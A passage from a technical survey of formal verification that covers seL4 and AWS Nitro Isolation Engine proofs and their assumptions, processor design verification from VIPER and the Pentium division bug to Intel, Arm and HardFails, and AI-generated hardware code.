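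Most of the work is proving facts assumed in the example. The list must be intact, so for each record x, following its link to the next record and then that record's link back must return to x. The verifiers have to show that the list code preserves this invariant and that no other pointer operation in the kernel damages the list. Klein and colleagues report that about 80% of the properties they proved concern preserving invariants.

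Inserting a record takes several writes, and the invariant is false between them. If an interrupt let other kernel code run at that moment, that code would find a broken list. The designers therefore run the kernel with interrupts mostly disabled and allow interruptions only at a few chosen points. They also limited the proof to a single processor core, because a second core could read the list at any time. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the proofs still apply only to single-core configurations and that work on a multicore version is in progress.

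The designers also moved decisions about memory out of the kernel. At startup, seL4 hands all free memory to the first user program. When that program wants a new page table, it has to supply a block of memory and ask the kernel to convert it. The kernel checks that the block is free and that the new object doesn't overlap any other. The verifiers only need to prove that this mechanism works. Klein and colleagues point out that the program making the decisions is still part of the trusted computing base.

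The last step in the chain is compilation. The verifiers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and C is ambiguous enough that a compiler may interpret a program differently from the proof. They check GCC's output instead of verifying GCC itself. An automatic tool uses two solvers and two proof assistants to compare each compiled binary with the meaning that the proof assigns to the C code. Miscompilation is a practical concern. The release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026) mention a workaround for GCC 14.2, which on RISC-V had miscompiled the call a program uses to give up the processor.

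The top-level security theorems depend on how engineers configure the system. According to the seL4 project's summary of its proofs, integrity requires that components meant to be isolated have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between domains that the scheduler gives separate time slots, not between every pair of programs. On some configurations, a verified initialiser sets up the system from a written description of who may access what. This removes one opportunity for error, but someone still has to write a description that grants the right access.

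### What the proof cost

Heiser estimates that the first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable frameworks. The proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

He also reports that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If a specification of size n takes n² units of effort, dividing it into k equal and independent modules reduces the effort to k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Dividing a microkernel saves little effort because its functions depend heavily on one another. By the same rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as large would need a hundred times the effort, or more than 1,000 person-years. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, so engineers who want a proof have to shrink the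 kernel first.

Heiser, who helped design seL4, argues that a verified kernel costs no more than conventionally engineered high-assurance code. He concedes that only a highly reusable component justifies the cost.

### What the proofs take as given

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold. If one of them is false, the kernel can fail without contradicting any theorem.

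About 340 lines of assembly on Arm handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. Code at this level saves one program's registers and restores another's, and a mistake can leave one program's value where another will read it. The July 2026 release of seL4 fixed one such mistake, in which the kernel mishandled the PAR_EL1 register when switching between virtual machines on Arm processors in hypervisor mode. With the right timing, one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another had written there and was about to read back. The flaw affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that context switching is correct. On the cloud server that a bank shares with a games company, this would be a limited breach of integrity between the two customers, even though the integrity theorem is sound.

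Another 1,200 lines of code start the kernel. The proof covers the kernel only after this boot code has loaded it and put it in a consistent initial state. Because the proof is by induction, it depends on the invariant holding in that state. If the boot code mistakenly listed the kernel's own memory as free and passed it to the first user program, the invariant would be false from the start, and that program could overwrite the kernel. The developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, down to an executable specification.

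The hardware assumption, though only one line in the list, requires that the processor behave as the formal model predicts, that nobody tamper with it, and that it stay within its operating conditions. The check on the binary uses formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, but Heiser notes that a given chip isn't guaranteed to follow them. If the address-translation unit allowed one forbidden access, the games company could read the bank's memory even though the kernel worked correctly.

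The proofs also leave out the management of caches and of the translation lookaside buffer, a small store in which the processor keeps recent address translations. When the kernel takes a page away from a program, it has to remove the old translation from this store. Otherwise, the program could continue to use the page after the kernel had given it to another program. A flaw in cache management has already allowed a program with enough authority to crash the whole system. The program could create an outdated reference to a page that was no longer mapped and then request cache maintenance on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, which led to a fatal fault. The flaw was present in every version before July 2026, including verified 32-bit Arm configurations, and the developers rated it critical.

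The assumption about virtual memory is subtler. The developers have verified the part of the kernel that protects programs from one another. But the kernel's own reads and writes also pass through address translation, and the model assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the verifiers worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must satisfy, then proved that it satisfies them. The proof checker could not detect a missing condition, which could let a write in the C code go to a different memory address from the one in the model.

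The most important assumption on a server concerns direct memory access. The proofs require that devices with such access be absent or well behaved, since a misbehaving network card could overwrite the kernel. The driver for such a device must therefore be verified too, even though it runs as an ordinary program. A unit that checks devices' memory accesses can limit this risk, and systems built on seL4 use one, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the proofs covers this unit.

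The last assumption on the list is false, as the developers acknowledge. The confidentiality theorem assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the model does not represent time. The theorem rules out leaks through values that the kernel stores, but does not cover what a program can learn by timing its own operations. Functional correctness and integrity do not depend on this assumption. seL4's researchers are designing mechanisms against timing channels, but *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) still listed verifying the newest ones among the next steps.

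The verification also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked the proof correctly. The developers consider these two assumptions far less likely to fail than the others.

*What the Proofs Assume* presents its list of assumptions as a strength, because it replaces thousands of lines of code that people would have to trust with a few small pieces they can inspect. That description fits the assembly and boot code, which together make up roughly an eighth of the kernel, but not the processor or the devices, which can be far more complex than seL4 itself. Heiser writes that verification takes the kernel "out of the TCB", meaning that nobody has to take its correctness on faith. The kernel is still part of the trusted computing base in the Orange Book's sense, because it still enforces the policy.

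### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

seL4 runs on many processors and boards with many optional features, and each combination of settings produces a different kernel. *Verified Configurations* lists what the developers have proved for each. Two later announcements bring the list up to date. The seL4 project reported that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and the July 2026 release notes added functional correctness for a real-time version on RISC-V, which can limit how much processor time each program uses.

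| Single-core configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes | Accounts differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes | No | No | No |
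| x86-64, without virtualisation | Yes, except the fast path | No | No | No |

The fast path is a separately optimised route through the kernel for the most frequent operations, and its proof on 64-bit RISC-V is still in progress. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a proof for the binary on RISC-V, but the configuration list does not include it. The first row applies in full only to some configurations. The list gives all four properties for the Sabre Lite board, but only the first for another 32-bit Arm configuration with floating-point support.

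None of these configurations would cover the cloud server, which has many cores, runs virtual machines and depends on the unit that checks devices' memory accesses. On 64-bit Arm, a provider could use a proved hypervisor mode but would lose the proof if it used more than one core. On x86-64, it would have no proof of any hypervisor mode.

### The defect record since 2009

The seL4 project states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proof. Over the same period, the developers found defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the code that relies on assumptions about the hardware. They also found some in mature features without proofs, such as multicore support and virtualisation on x86-64.

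Comparing seL4's verified and unverified code is better than comparing seL4 with another kernel, because the same people wrote and tested both kinds of code. The developers run hundreds of tests for every change, so the unverified code was not neglected. Work on proving the real-time version correct still exposed a number of issues, which the July 2026 release fixed. That release also fixed a flaw in x86-64 virtualisation that had been in three successive versions. The flaw let a hostile guest, working with the program that manages it, run arbitrary code with the kernel's full privileges.

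The claim of zero defects comes from the project itself, although the code and proofs are public and an outsider who found a counterexample could publish it. The claim covers only defects in verified code, but users run a verified configuration, which also includes the cache and context-switching code that failed. In March 2026 Heiser wrote that the verification implies there can be no kernel crashes. Four months later the project announced the critical crash in cache maintenance. The crash did not invalidate the theorem, but Heiser's statement was true only under the proof's assumptions, which he had mentioned earlier in the article.

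### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already had a hypervisor, so it could not start from a small kernel. The Nitro Hypervisor, in use since 2017, isolated virtual machines but also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, that complexity made a proof much harder, and AWS had not designed the hypervisor for verification.

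The engineers therefore built a separation kernel, the Isolation Engine, underneath the Nitro Hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, which memory to give it and when to run it, but no longer has the privilege to carry out these decisions. For any operation on a customer's memory or registers, it sends a request to the Isolation Engine, which checks the request before acting. The engine works mainly by controlling a second set of address translation tables, which determines what memory each customer can reach. A guest operating system translates its programs' addresses into addresses it treats as physical, and the hardware then uses the second set to translate these into real physical addresses.

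For the cloud server, the split removes most of the hypervisor from the trusted computing base for confidentiality and integrity. The hypervisor must still be trusted for availability, because it does the scheduling and could stop running the bank's virtual machine. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the announcement to researchers, Mulligan (2025) lists seL4 and SeKVM among the engine's inspirations. SeKVM is a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor that researchers at Columbia University had similarly divided into a small verified core and a large untrusted remainder.

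AWS wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of the Rust programming language. Rust's rules prevent many memory errors. The subset leaves out advanced features such as dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses which version of a function to call while it runs. The verifiers could then define the meaning of every remaining construct in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that seL4's developers also use.

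They wrote the specifications in separation logic, which addresses the difficulty that seL4's verifiers met with the linked list. In this logic, P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. Suppose address x holds 1 and address y holds 2:

**x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2**

After the program writes 5 to x, separation logic lets the verifier conclude x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 2 immediately. In ordinary logic, the verifier would first have to prove that x and y are different addresses, and a structure with many pointers would need such a proof for every pair. More generally, if code takes memory from P to Q, separation logic implies that it also takes P ∗ R to Q ∗ R, for any R about memory that the code doesn't touch. The verifier can therefore prove a function correct by looking only at the memory the function uses.

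Each function has a contract that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. To prove a contract, the verifiers compute the weakest precondition, the least that has to be true at the start for the code to end as promised. If the code adds two 64-bit numbers x and y, the weakest precondition includes x + y < 2⁶⁴, because otherwise the sum would not fit in 64 bits. This condition follows if the contract requires x and y to be below 2⁶³ before the function runs. The contracts also require that the function always finishes, so a program that loops forever cannot satisfy them, although it could satisfy the factorial specification.

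Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends a request to switch itself on. It must already be on to do so. The contract requires the engine to return the error "already on" and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The full specification of this small case is long, mainly because it has to record all the earlier checks the request has passed.

The verifiers then used refinement to connect the contracts to a simpler description, in which each request is a single step, and proved the security theorems for that description. Chong, Dockins and colleagues summarise the theorems in an abstract for ITP 2026, a conference on interactive theorem proving. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference with an exception for information that the policy allows a guest to release. The integrity theorem is that operations on one virtual machine do not change the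 private state of any other. The engine also clears memory before reusing it, so it avoids the fault of the hypothetical hypervisor that gave the bank's old pages to the games company.

seL4's developers avoided concurrency, but AWS could not because the server processors have up to 192 cores. Mulligan reports that the team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the engine's locks and similar mechanisms correct. Anyone assessing the whole verification would have to examine how these results connect to the main proof in Isabelle/HOL.

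### What the Nitro proofs cover

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. They had grown to 330,000 lines by June 2026, when AWS made the engine available to customers on its Graviton5 processors. Amazon Science calls their scale comparable to seL4's, which is true of the first seL4 proof, but the seL4 proofs have since grown to a million lines.

The December announcement stated that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", such as creating a virtual machine and mapping memory. The ITP abstract uses similar words but then lists what the proofs actually cover, which includes the core requests for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of memory faults and other aborts. The verifiers still have to extend the proofs to other functions, including PCI device management and the virtual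 interrupt controller.

If the engine assigned a PCI device, such as a network card or disk, to the wrong customer, or let it reach the wrong memory, the device could bypass the translation tables that the proofs describe. As with seL4, the part of AWS's system that handles devices lies outside the proof. An error in the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals to guests, could at least disturb a customer's software.

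Saidi states the claim more carefully in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, saying that isolation holds for any sequence of events "covered by the verification". He gives the correctness of the Rust compiler and of the hardware as examples of assumptions and refers readers to a white paper for details. seL4's strongest configuration does not assume a correct compiler, because a tool checks the binary. Readers could check the white paper against seL4's list of assumptions, starting with those about boot code, assembly, caches and timing.

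AWS describes the result as the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud, but only the Isolation Engine is verified, not the larger hypervisor above it. If the engine works, it protects the confidentiality and integrity of customers' data even without a proof of the larger hypervisor, because the design gives that hypervisor no direct access to the data. But the proofs do not yet cover devices, so they do not fully support AWS's description.

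### How a proof lapses

A kernel's correctness proof applies only to the particular code that was verified. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, tells users that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel, and that building on a verified configuration does not give them a system that enforces isolation. In 2024 the seL4 project counted 18 of its 32 configurations as verified. seL4's *Supported platforms* includes several RISC-V boards that have no proof configuration.

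The C proof covers the source code after preprocessing, the step that selects the parts a given configuration needs. If a build option changes the preprocessed code, the proof does not cover the resulting kernel. Until July 2026, two Arm options had different defaults in ordinary and verification builds, so a user who changed nothing could get an unverified kernel. The developers have since made the defaults match.

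A proof also stops applying when the code changes. If an engineer adds a system call or fixes a bug, someone must repair the proof and run the checker again. An analysis can become outdated even if the code stays the same. seL4's developers had calculated upper limits on how long the kernel's operations take, using Arm's published figures for how long each instruction takes. The analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing these figures. The developers have recently redone it for open-source RISC-V processors.

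A verified component can easily end up running on an unproved configuration. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) built a gate for web requests and proved that it accepts exactly those its policy permits. They run it on seL4 alongside unverified components such as the network driver and the login service. They state in the abstract that seL4 ensures that every request passes through the gate and that the unverified components cannot corrupt it. In their table of assumptions, they add that the seL4 version they deployed "is not the fully verified seL4 configuration" and includes unverified boot and platform code.

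The theorem about the gate's decisions still holds because it does not depend on seL4, but the claim that nothing can bypass or corrupt the gate is weaker than the abstract suggests. The table also gives x86 as the target. For x86-64, seL4's developers have proved that the C code matches its specification, but they have not proved integrity, the property that would stop one component from altering another. Even switching to the verified x86-64 configuration would therefore not provide the integrity theorem, which is the most relevant one. Iammongkol and colleagues disclose the gap plainly enough for a reader to work this out.

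Outsiders can make such a check for seL4 because its configuration files, source code and proofs are public. AWS customers depend on the company for now. Saidi says that AWS will maintain the proofs as it adds features, and that it plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. An inspector would need to establish which version of the engine the servers run and whether the proofs were complete for that version when AWS deployed it.

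## Verifying the processor design

The proofs of seL4 and of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine assume a correct processor. Removing that assumption requires a proof that the processor's circuit behaves as its instruction set manual specifies. Engineers have proved this for parts of commercial processors and for some small complete processors, but no vendor appears to have published such a proof for a complete server processor.

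### From the instruction manual to the chip

The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the documented behaviour of a processor's instructions that is visible to software. In this description, the processor runs one instruction at a time, and an addition changes one register and perhaps a few status flags.

Engineers describe the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), in source code that specifies what happens in each clock cycle. At this level, the processor works on many instructions at once, predicts which way a branch will go, and passes a result directly to the next instruction before storing it. None of this should be visible to software.

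A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a network of logic gates. Other tools turn the gates into a layout, which is the pattern of shapes for each layer of the chip. A factory then makes the chip from the layout.

| Step | Typical error | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| ISA to RTL | An instruction picks up an outdated value because another is still in progress | Theorem proving, model checking, simulation |
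| RTL to gates | The synthesis tool or a manual optimisation changes the logic | Equivalence checking |
| Gates to layout | A connection is missing, or a signal arrives too late | Comparison of the layout with the circuit, timing analysis |
| Layout to silicon | A manufacturing defect, or deliberate tampering | Tests and inspection of finished chips |

The step from the ISA to the RTL is the hardest to verify because the two descriptions have little in common. Theorem proving works well for arithmetic, where a short formula specifies the answer but two 80-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, too many to test. Model checking suits control logic, such as the rules about what may write to which register.

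Equivalence checking is more automatic. The gate-level design usually keeps the same registers as the RTL, so a tool can compare the logic that feeds each register separately. It combines the two versions' outputs with exclusive-or and uses a solver to search for an input that makes the result 1. If none exists, the two versions compute the same function.

### One property on a small circuit

Suppose a small processor has a protected register p that only privileged software may change. A mode bit m is 1 while privileged software runs and 0 while a user program runs. A signal w is 1 in any cycle in which the current instruction tries to write to p. An eight-bit counter c starts at 0 and goes up by one whenever the circuit refuses a write. The property to prove is:

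**Whenever m = 0, p keeps its value in the next cycle.**

The designer once added a shortcut for testing the chip and forgot to remove it, so the circuit accepts a write when:

**w = 1 and (m = 1 or c = 200)**

A user program can exploit this by trying to write 201 times. The circuit refuses the first 200 attempts and accepts the last.

A bounded model checker that searches the first 100 cycles after a reset finds no violation. Its result is correct, but a 1 GHz processor completes 100 cycles in a tenth of a microsecond. A bound of 201 cycles would expose the attack, though the engineer doesn't know that number in advance. With a 64-bit counter, the attack could start too late for any search that works forward from the reset to find it.

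An unbounded proof can use induction instead. Suppose the designer makes the counter return to 0 after 99. The shortcut is still there, but c never reaches 200, so the property holds. A solver that looks for a bad step from an arbitrary state will still report one, with m = 0, w = 1 and c = 200. This is a false alarm, since the circuit can't get into that state. To rule it out, the engineer supplies the invariant c ≤ 99:

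- At reset c = 0, so the invariant holds.
- In one cycle c either stays the same, rises by one from a value below 99, or goes from 99 to 0. It is still at most 99.
- If c ≤ 99, then c is not 200, so the circuit refuses every write while m = 0.

Together these cover every cycle of every run. Equivalence checking would not have caught the original mistake, because gates that implement the shortcut match the RTL. The property also does not restrict how m gets its value. If a user program could set m to 1, it could then change p without violating the property.

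### The VIPER claim

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), which had built the separation kernel that Rushby described, designed a 32-bit microprocessor for uses such as aircraft, reactor control and medical instruments. It was called VIPER, for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, its developers wanted to avoid the bugs that testing can miss in a chip too complex to test exhaustively. They set out to specify the processor formally and prove that the detailed design implemented the specification. VIPER became the first commercially available microprocessor whose design was claimed to have been proved correct, according to MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991).

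VIPER's designers described it at several levels, from the execution of whole instructions down to gates. In *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (1987), Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave a machine-checked proof that the top two levels are equivalent. Both are abstract descriptions of what the processor does, not circuits. In 1988 she reported on the next level down, the block model, which describes the processor as a set of connected units. She also warned in that report against careless use of the word "verification".

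Her proofs did not extend to the gates. RSRE had its own method for comparing a hardware module with its gates, but this did not provide one machine-checked proof covering every level from instructions to gates. Brock and Hunt (1990), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found that machine-assisted proof had shown some levels to be consistent, but that nobody had completed the verification.

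Meanwhile, products were being sold as "verified" or "mathematically proved". Cohn responded in 1989 with an article on what such words can mean for hardware, stressing that she did not want to discredit the research. The dispute was over the meaning of "proof" and did not depend on the chip malfunctioning. People who took the word to mean an unbroken chain of formal deductions thought the claim was false, while those who accepted a mixture of formal proof, informal mathematics and systematic checks could defend it.

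The disagreement led Charter Technologies, a British company that sold development tools for VIPER, to sue the Ministry of Defence, alleging that it had misrepresented how far the design had been proved. The company went into liquidation before the case reached trial. According to a June 1991 message cited by MacKenzie (2006) in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, the suit was withdrawn, so no court decided what a seller may call proved. In practice, a buyer needs to know which two levels of the design a proof connects. VIPER's best-established proof connected two levels well above the circuit.

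### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong results for division. For example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the affected chips returned about 1.33374. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. After public protest, it offered them to everyone and took a $475 million charge.

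The Pentium worked out a quotient two bits at a time. At each step it used a table to choose a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and then replaced the remainder r by a new one, where d is the divisor:

**r′ = 4r − q × d**

The division method works only if the remainder r stays between −⅔d and ⅔d, where d is the divisor. If r reaches ⅔d, the next step multiplies it by 4 to get 8⁄3 d, and the digit 2 subtracts 2d, which brings the remainder back to ⅔d. The Pentium's table lacked five entries that should have held 2, and the circuit read 0 instead. With 0, nothing is subtracted, so the new remainder would be 8⁄3 d, four times the limit. Later digits can't correct this, because multiplying by 4 and subtracting even 2d leaves a larger remainder than before.

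Few pairs of numbers lead to the missing entries, so random tests were likely to miss them. A proof must cover them because it has to show, for every reachable entry, that the chosen digit keeps the remainder within its limits.

### Proof in place of testing at Intel

Intel first verified all of a processor's floating-point arithmetic with the Pentium Pro, in a one-off research project. For the Pentium 4, the product team did the work itself. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) explains why proof stayed confined to such areas for years. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets the credit. A small amount of formal verification then finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few more bugs at high cost. Managers therefore chose formal verification only where a missed error would be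 very visible and expensive, as the division bug had been.

For the Core i7, Intel went further and made proof the main way of checking each core's execution cluster before manufacture. This cluster carries out the computation for all microinstructions, the small internal steps into which the processor breaks its instructions. Intel dropped the usual testing of the cluster, in which engineers run random inputs until they have covered a list of interesting situations. The design had over 2,700 distinct microinstructions. Five to eight people worked on the verification at a time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues call this comparable to a typical testing team, if slightly large.

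Their main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator feeds the circuit particular bits, such as 0 and 1. A symbolic simulator feeds it variables such as a and b, and each wire then carries a formula. If a one-bit adder's output is a ⊕ b, one run has covered all four input combinations. The verifiers compared the resulting formulas with a specification of each microinstruction. Multiplication and division produced formulas too large to handle at once, so they split these operations into smaller steps. For control logic they needed inductive invariants, as in the small circuit above, and the invariant for the whole cluster had about 800 parts.

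The proofs also relied on assumptions about the signals that the rest of the processor sends to the cluster. Intel automatically converted each assumption into a check that ran during simulations of the full chip. These checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive. They could not confirm that the remaining assumptions always hold, because full-chip simulation ran at only two or three cycles per second, and all the simulation before manufacture added up to only a few minutes of running time on a real processor.

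Three bugs in the cluster still reached the first chips, the fewest for any cluster, and Intel fixed them before the design was ready for production.

- The processor signalled an event incorrectly when it stored negative infinity in a particular way. The specification had treated that condition as irrelevant.
- If two programs sharing a core announced at the same moment whether they were running 64-bit code, one program's value could replace the other's. The verifiers had not yet reached that piece of logic.
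- Some memory accesses raised the wrong type of fault. The cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory system correctly, but the protocol itself was wrong.

Full-chip tests caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. In one, the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier processor and lacked the same intended change. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to wrong specifications and two to unfinished work, so none came from a failure of the proof method. The bug involving two programs would matter to the bank and the games company sharing a server, because software on one thread could disturb a setting belonging to software on the other.

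### Checking whole instructions at Arm

Intel's proofs covered the path of data through one cluster. Arm's ISA-Formal, described in 2016, checks instructions from decoding to completion, including how they affect one another. In Arm's experience, most errors enter when engineers turn a processor's planned internal structure into RTL and then optimise it, so the tool checks the RTL directly.

A check starts with an empty processor and lets the model checker feed in any sequence of instructions, up to a limit. It then examines one instruction, such as an addition. Extra logic reads the register values that software would see just before and just after the addition takes effect, and the check compares the change with what the ISA specifies. Because the earlier instructions can be anything, the model checker itself searches for combinations that cause errors.

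In one case, formal verification found that an instruction could read its input from the wrong place when the preceding instruction was conditional and its condition did not hold. The shortest program that triggered the bug had five instructions, which had to line up correctly with the processor's two parallel pipelines. About a dozen handwritten properties were enough to expose the bug in two minutes of computing time.

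Arm's application-processor architecture has 1,280 instruction encodings, described in more than 2,500 pages, so writing every property by hand was unattractive. Arm turned its reference manuals into an executable specification, which a tool translates into checks for the model checker. Each new processor needs its own logic to read out the register values, usually about 2,500 lines. By 2016 Arm had applied ISA-Formal to eight processors, three in small trials and five in production use, and had found bugs in all of them. The method also exposed mistakes in the specification. Reid (2016), in *Verifying against the official ARM specification*, welcomed this as a "virtuous circle" that made the specification more accurate.

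ISA-Formal was mainly a way of finding bugs. Its searches were bounded, so they could not rule out errors that appear only after a sequence of instructions longer than the bound. It relied on other methods for floating-point arithmetic and the memory system. To verify a whole core, Arm would still have had to cover exception handling, instruction fetch and the memory management unit, which the bank's isolation depends on.

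### Bugs that standard tools missed

Counting the bugs that a company found does not show how many it missed. In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) measured this more directly by testing detection methods on a design with known bugs. They used PULPissimo, an open-source chip design that combines memory and peripherals with a small processor based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement. With colleagues at Intel, they planted 21 security bugs, most of them modelled on publicly reported vulnerabilities. The design already contained another ten, which brought their list to 31.

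The researchers first ran a competition in which 54 teams looked for bugs, mostly by reading the RTL and simulating it. They then tried to find the same 31 bugs with JasperGold, a commercial formal verification platform that chip makers use widely. One of the two JasperGold tools they used checked properties like the one on the protected register, and the other looked for forbidden information flows. The researchers already knew where each bug was, so they could write a property to match it.

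Even so, the formal tools found only 15 of the 31 bugs and missed 12 of the 21 planted ones. The researchers managed to write properties for only 17 of the bugs, but the tools usually found a bug when they had a property for it. The main difficulty was stating the properties in a form the tools could check, which would be harder still for engineers who don't know the bugs in advance.

Detection varied with the kind of harm:

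- The tools found 67% of the bugs that could disable part of the chip.
- They found 60% of those that gave software more privileges than it should have.
- They found only 17% of those that leaked secrets.
- They missed the single bug that allowed code injection.

One of the missed privilege bugs let user programs write to a privileged control register, violating almost the same property as the small circuit above. The relevant module had only 745 lines, so size does not obviously explain why the tools missed the bug. Another missed bug left an encryption key in unprotected memory. On a real chip, firmware decides whether that memory is protected, so this could not be determined from the RTL alone, and the tools did not analyse hardware and firmware together.

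When the researchers loaded the entire design, the tool ran out of memory and crashed, so they had to choose which modules to include when checking each property. A wrong choice can hide a bug that depends on an omitted module.

The competitors found 11 of the 16 bugs that the tools missed, and neither found the other five. The tools found some bugs that the competitors missed, including a debug unit that checked only 31 of the 32 bits of a password. The comparison somewhat favours people, since several of the ten existing bugs were on the list only because competitors had reported them.

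Dessouky and colleagues also concluded that standard tools could not express properties about timing or the contents of caches, but that is no longer true in general. Tan, Fisseha and colleagues used JasperGold in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) to prove that a small circuit leaks nothing through its outputs or its timing. Later research has extended such proofs to processors using leakage contracts, which are formal statements of everything a processor may reveal through timing.

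### How much of a processor proofs can cover

Tan and colleagues made their proof feasible by reducing how much of the system has to be trusted. In their design, called Sequestered Encryption, software handles only encrypted data. A small unit inside the processor decrypts two values, performs an operation such as addition or comparison, and encrypts the result before releasing it. The unit runs no software. Programs cannot branch on a secret, so the order of instructions reveals nothing about it. Instead, they can use the unit to choose between two encrypted values.

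The researchers proved by hand that no program can extract a secret if every instruction meets certain requirements. They then used JasperGold to check several versions of the circuit against those requirements, and found the leaks in four faulty ones. They assumed that the random number generator, key exchange and encryption were secure. On the cloud server, such a unit would remove most of the processor from the trusted computing base for confidentiality, but it would not stop the rest of the processor from corrupting or deleting the bank's data. Tan and colleagues claim only confidentiality for their approach, and say that complex systems "easily exceed the capabilities" of current proof methods.

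Complete processors that have been formally verified also tend to be small. The verification company Axiomise reported exhaustive proofs for a family of low-power RISC-V cores in *Formal Verification of Low-Power RISC-V Processors*, and found bugs in cores that others had already verified and sent for manufacture. Since the 1990s, academic teams have proved more complex processors correct, including ones that execute instructions out of order, but often by verifying simplified models instead of the RTL.

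CHERI adds hardware capabilities to an instruction set. These are pointers that carry the limits of the memory they may reach and the kinds of access they permit, and the processor blocks any other access. This gives verifiers more to check, but also a precise security rule to check against. Researchers have written formal definitions of the Arm, RISC-V and CHERI-MIPS instruction sets that are complete enough to boot operating systems. In 2025 researchers at Oxford and elsewhere used such a definition to verify the RTL of CHERIoT-Ibex, a RISC-V core with CHERI protection, proving that its exchanges with memory always match the definition. CHERIoT-Ibex is designed for embedded devices and lacks the address translation that a cloud server needs.

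A server processor is far larger. In 2009, an Intel core had four clusters, each with a few hundred thousand lines of RTL, and the proof of the execution cluster did not model memory or caches. The microcode, which Kaivola and colleagues consider about as complex as a cluster, needs its own proof. One approach, described in *Microcode Verification*, is to prove sequences of microinstructions correct on an abstract model and connect that model to the hardware with further proofs. A server chip also has multiple cores connected through shared memory. Vendors use formal methods selectively on large cores. In *Formal Verification of Macro-op Cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and Its Successor CPU*, Agrawal describes using them alongside other techniques on one important new feature of the A77, a high-end Arm core.

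AI systems can now write much of the RTL for individual blocks. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *BEHAVE*, gave language models written specifications for 60 hardware tasks in areas such as cryptography and signal processing. For each task, a model had up to 60 turns with development tools to write both the circuit and a reference program to test it against. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, produced an acceptable circuit for 88.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Training on tasks that the system had partly found for itself raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 55% to 75%.

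"Acceptable" here means that a circuit matched a hidden reference program on a finite set of tests and passed every safety check. The tests include random inputs and inputs generated by a solver to reach unusual cases. The solver can prove that some failures are impossible within a fixed bound, but like the 100-cycle search on the small circuit, the proof doesn't cover what happens after that bound.

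The hidden reference program matters even more because a model that misreads the specification can make the same mistake in its circuit and in its own reference program, and the two will then agree. Intel's engineers missed a bug in a similar way when the circuit and the specification were based on the same outdated assumption. Wu and colleagues can catch such errors because they have a hidden reference that people have reviewed. A team designing a new processor would not have one. If an AI system supplied a machine-checked proof instead of test results, the team would no longer have to trust the system's reasoning, but would still have to check that the specification was right.

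## Verifying boot code and device firmware

A correct processor will run an attacker's kernel as readily as a verified kernel. The proofs about seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine therefore apply to a server only if its firmware has loaded the verified code and left the hardware in the state the proofs assume. Firmware runs before any operating system can protect it, and much of its correct behavior is specific to the chip.

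### The first code after a reset

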